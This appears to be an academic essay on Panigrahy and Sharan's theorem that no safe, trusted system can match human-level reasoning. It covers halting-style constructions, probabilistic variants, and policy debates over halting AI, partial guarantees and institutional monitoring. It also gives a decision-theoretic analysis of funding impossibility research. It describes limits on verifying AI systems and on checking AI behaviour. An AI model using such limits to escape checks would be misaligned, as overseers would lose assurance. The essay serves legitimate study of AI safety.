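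The theorem looks less alarming when the system is a person. Suppose Alice never gives a false answer, though she may decline to answer, and Bob trusts her. He asks, "Will you answer no to this question?" Answering yes would be false because she didn't answer no, and answering no would be false because she did. She has to decline, so Bob knows that the correct answer is no.

By the same standard, Alice does not have human-level ability. This shows that the theorem's definition of AGI also excludes safe and trusted people, though it does not refute the theorem. The theorem therefore gives no reason to trust people over machines, and Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is generally superior. Verified software is also unaffected, since a reliable proof checker remains useful even though it cannot settle every question its users can.

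Part of the result still holds at realistic sizes. For any time limit, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that will not stop within the limit. People who trust the system can show this in a few lines, but a safe system has to run for almost the full time before it can give that answer. With a limit of a trillion steps on a machine that performs a billion a second, this takes about 17 minutes.

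A looser standard of safety does not remove the problem either. Suppose the system may answer "stops" with any probability p, as long as the program's real chance of stopping is within 0.25 of p. A program can sample the system's answers many times and do the opposite. If p is above one half, the program almost always runs forever. If p is below one half but above zero, it almost always stops. If p is exactly one half, it usually goes on sampling forever. In each case p is too far from the program's real chance of stopping. The system can therefore never answer "stops" for this program, even though the program then stops at least 99 per cent of the time.

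This looser standard still has to hold for every program, so it does not cover a system whose probabilities are accurate on average over the programs people actually submit. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that a safe system could solve a vast number of interesting problems.

One of their lemmas omits a necessary assumption, that A is safe. The lemma states that A can never answer "yes" about the program built to defeat it, but a system that answers "yes" to everything is a counterexample. The theorem already assumes that A is safe, so its conclusion stands.

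A more ambitious attempt gives A the premise that it is safe, so that it can reason as people do. It would then conclude that G stops and answer "yes", which would make G run forever. The attempt fails because A's answer, unlike a person's, changes the fact it reports, not because A lacks intelligence. Pairing A with a person who handles questions about A avoids the difficulty in practice.

A proof can't settle whether the theorem matters outside mathematics, so that question needs predictions. Panigrahy and Sharan speculate that programs that call the AI checking them may be plausible once systems have general abilities. Someone who agrees could predict that developers will find useful programs that a reliable AI checker cannot approve because they call the checker. Years of AI-checked software without such a case would count against the prediction.

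*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a later version of Panigrahy and Sharan's paper, replaces "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning". It also extends the proof to many other properties of programs. The new terms are less likely to mislead, although "human-level" still suggests a claim about general ability. Under the paper's definition, a system could stop counting as human-level because people began to trust it, even if its abilities had not changed.

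### From a theorem to a policy

An argument that passes every test still does not determine what anyone should do. Cuffaro makes a similar point about Bell's theorem, which limits a certain kind of description and becomes a no-go theorem only when someone adds premises about what the description is for. Dardashti observes that people who wanted a goal for different reasons may draw different lessons from a proof that it is unreachable.

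People have used the theorem that no procedure can verify every AI system to support three different policies. One is a halt to the development of advanced AI. The theorem supports a halt only if the systems developers would build are among those nobody can verify, using them without a guarantee would do more harm than giving them up, and governments could enforce the halt. MIRI has called for stopping AI development until someone solves the alignment problem, and Großmann objects that this treats alignment as something people can solve once and for all. If they cannot, the halt would be permanent, which is much harder to defend than a temporary one.

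Others would accept partial guarantees, such as a failure rate that is low but not zero. They would need evidence that they can measure the failure rate under real conditions and that society can recover from the remaining failures. For example, a one-in-a-million failure rate is acceptable if a failure spoils a translation, but not if it could kill everyone.

Großmann wants to invest more in institutions. He argues that even well-aligned systems can do damage in combination or through their effects on society. In one of his examples, a program sends more police to an area, the police record more crime there, and the program then sends still more police. He recommends monitoring the effects of AI after release, keeping the people who deploy it accountable, and preparing public bodies for large numbers of automated applications. He warns that waiting for a solution to alignment could delay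 measures that are already needed.

Großmann's conclusion holds only if institutions can detect and repair harm faster than AI causes it, and if extra money would achieve more there than in alignment research. His own argument makes the first condition uncertain, since he thinks the effects of intervening in complex societies are hard to predict. If that unpredictability rules out guarantees about AI, it also rules them out for institutions. He reasonably asks only that institutions be resilient, but alignment research could also aim for partial success. He does accept that institutional work and alignment research should complement each other.

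### The costs of overreading and underreading

People who read too much into an impossibility argument may abandon research that would have worked, while those who take it too lightly may deploy systems that nobody can make safe. How strong the argument has to be depends on the decision it is meant to inform.

Let q be the probability that a planned system cannot be made safe. Deploying it in that case does harm D, while holding back a system that could have been made safe loses benefits L. Holding back has the lower expected cost when qD is greater than (1 − q)L, or

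$$q > \frac{L}{L + D}.$$

If the harm would be 99 times the lost benefits, holding back is better whenever q is above 1 per cent.

Let q be the probability that success is impossible, c the money wasted by continuing research if it is, and R the value lost by stopping if success is possible. Stopping is better only when q is greater than R/(R + c). If R is 99 times c, q has to be above 99 per cent. A moderately convincing impossibility argument can therefore justify delaying a product without justifying an end to the research that might make it safe.

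These numbers are only illustrations, and the sums leave out some complications. Alignment research can itself do harm if it makes an unsafe system look safe or helps developers build more powerful ones. Holding back may also achieve little if a competitor deploys a similar system. And if D is large enough, even a very poor argument seems to justify a halt, so people should settle how likely the argument is to be right before they multiply by the stakes. Yudkowsky, quoted in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly wrote that people should study a challenge in the best available technical detail before declaring it impossible, especially when much depends on the answer.

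The two errors also differ in how easily people can correct them. Researchers who wrongly abandon an approach can return to it, as they did with neural networks, though this may take decades. If a deployed system causes a catastrophe, people may have no chance to try again.

### Whether to fund the search for impossibility proofs

Brcic and Yampolskiy argue that impossibility theorems help researchers direct their efforts and manage risk even when nobody knows whether a solution exists. Hossenfelder adds that such theorems show why a particular direction is unpromising. Work on them also costs little compared with training large models, and one good theorem could save several teams from pursuing the same hopeless plan.

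In *Against the No-Go Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics* (2013), the philosopher Federico Laudisa complains that physicists keep trying to prove ever stricter negative results about quantum mechanics, even though the conditions those results require are hard to justify. According to Dardashti, Laudisa suspects that this search lets people postpone the harder job of specifying what quantum theory is about. Alignment researchers face a similar temptation, because Turing's method can produce a new theorem for almost any definition of safety, while defining harm well enough to be useful is much harder.

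The case for funding some of this work is stronger, because the cost is small and a result about methods that developers use could change their plans. The 2026 theorem about debate is a good model, since it identified the black-box assumption that researchers would have to drop. Another proof that no verifier works on every program would add little. To separate the two kinds of proposal, a funder could ask applicants to name in advance an alignment plan that someone is pursuing and that their theorem would rule out. The same grant could pay a second team to look for a way around the theorem.
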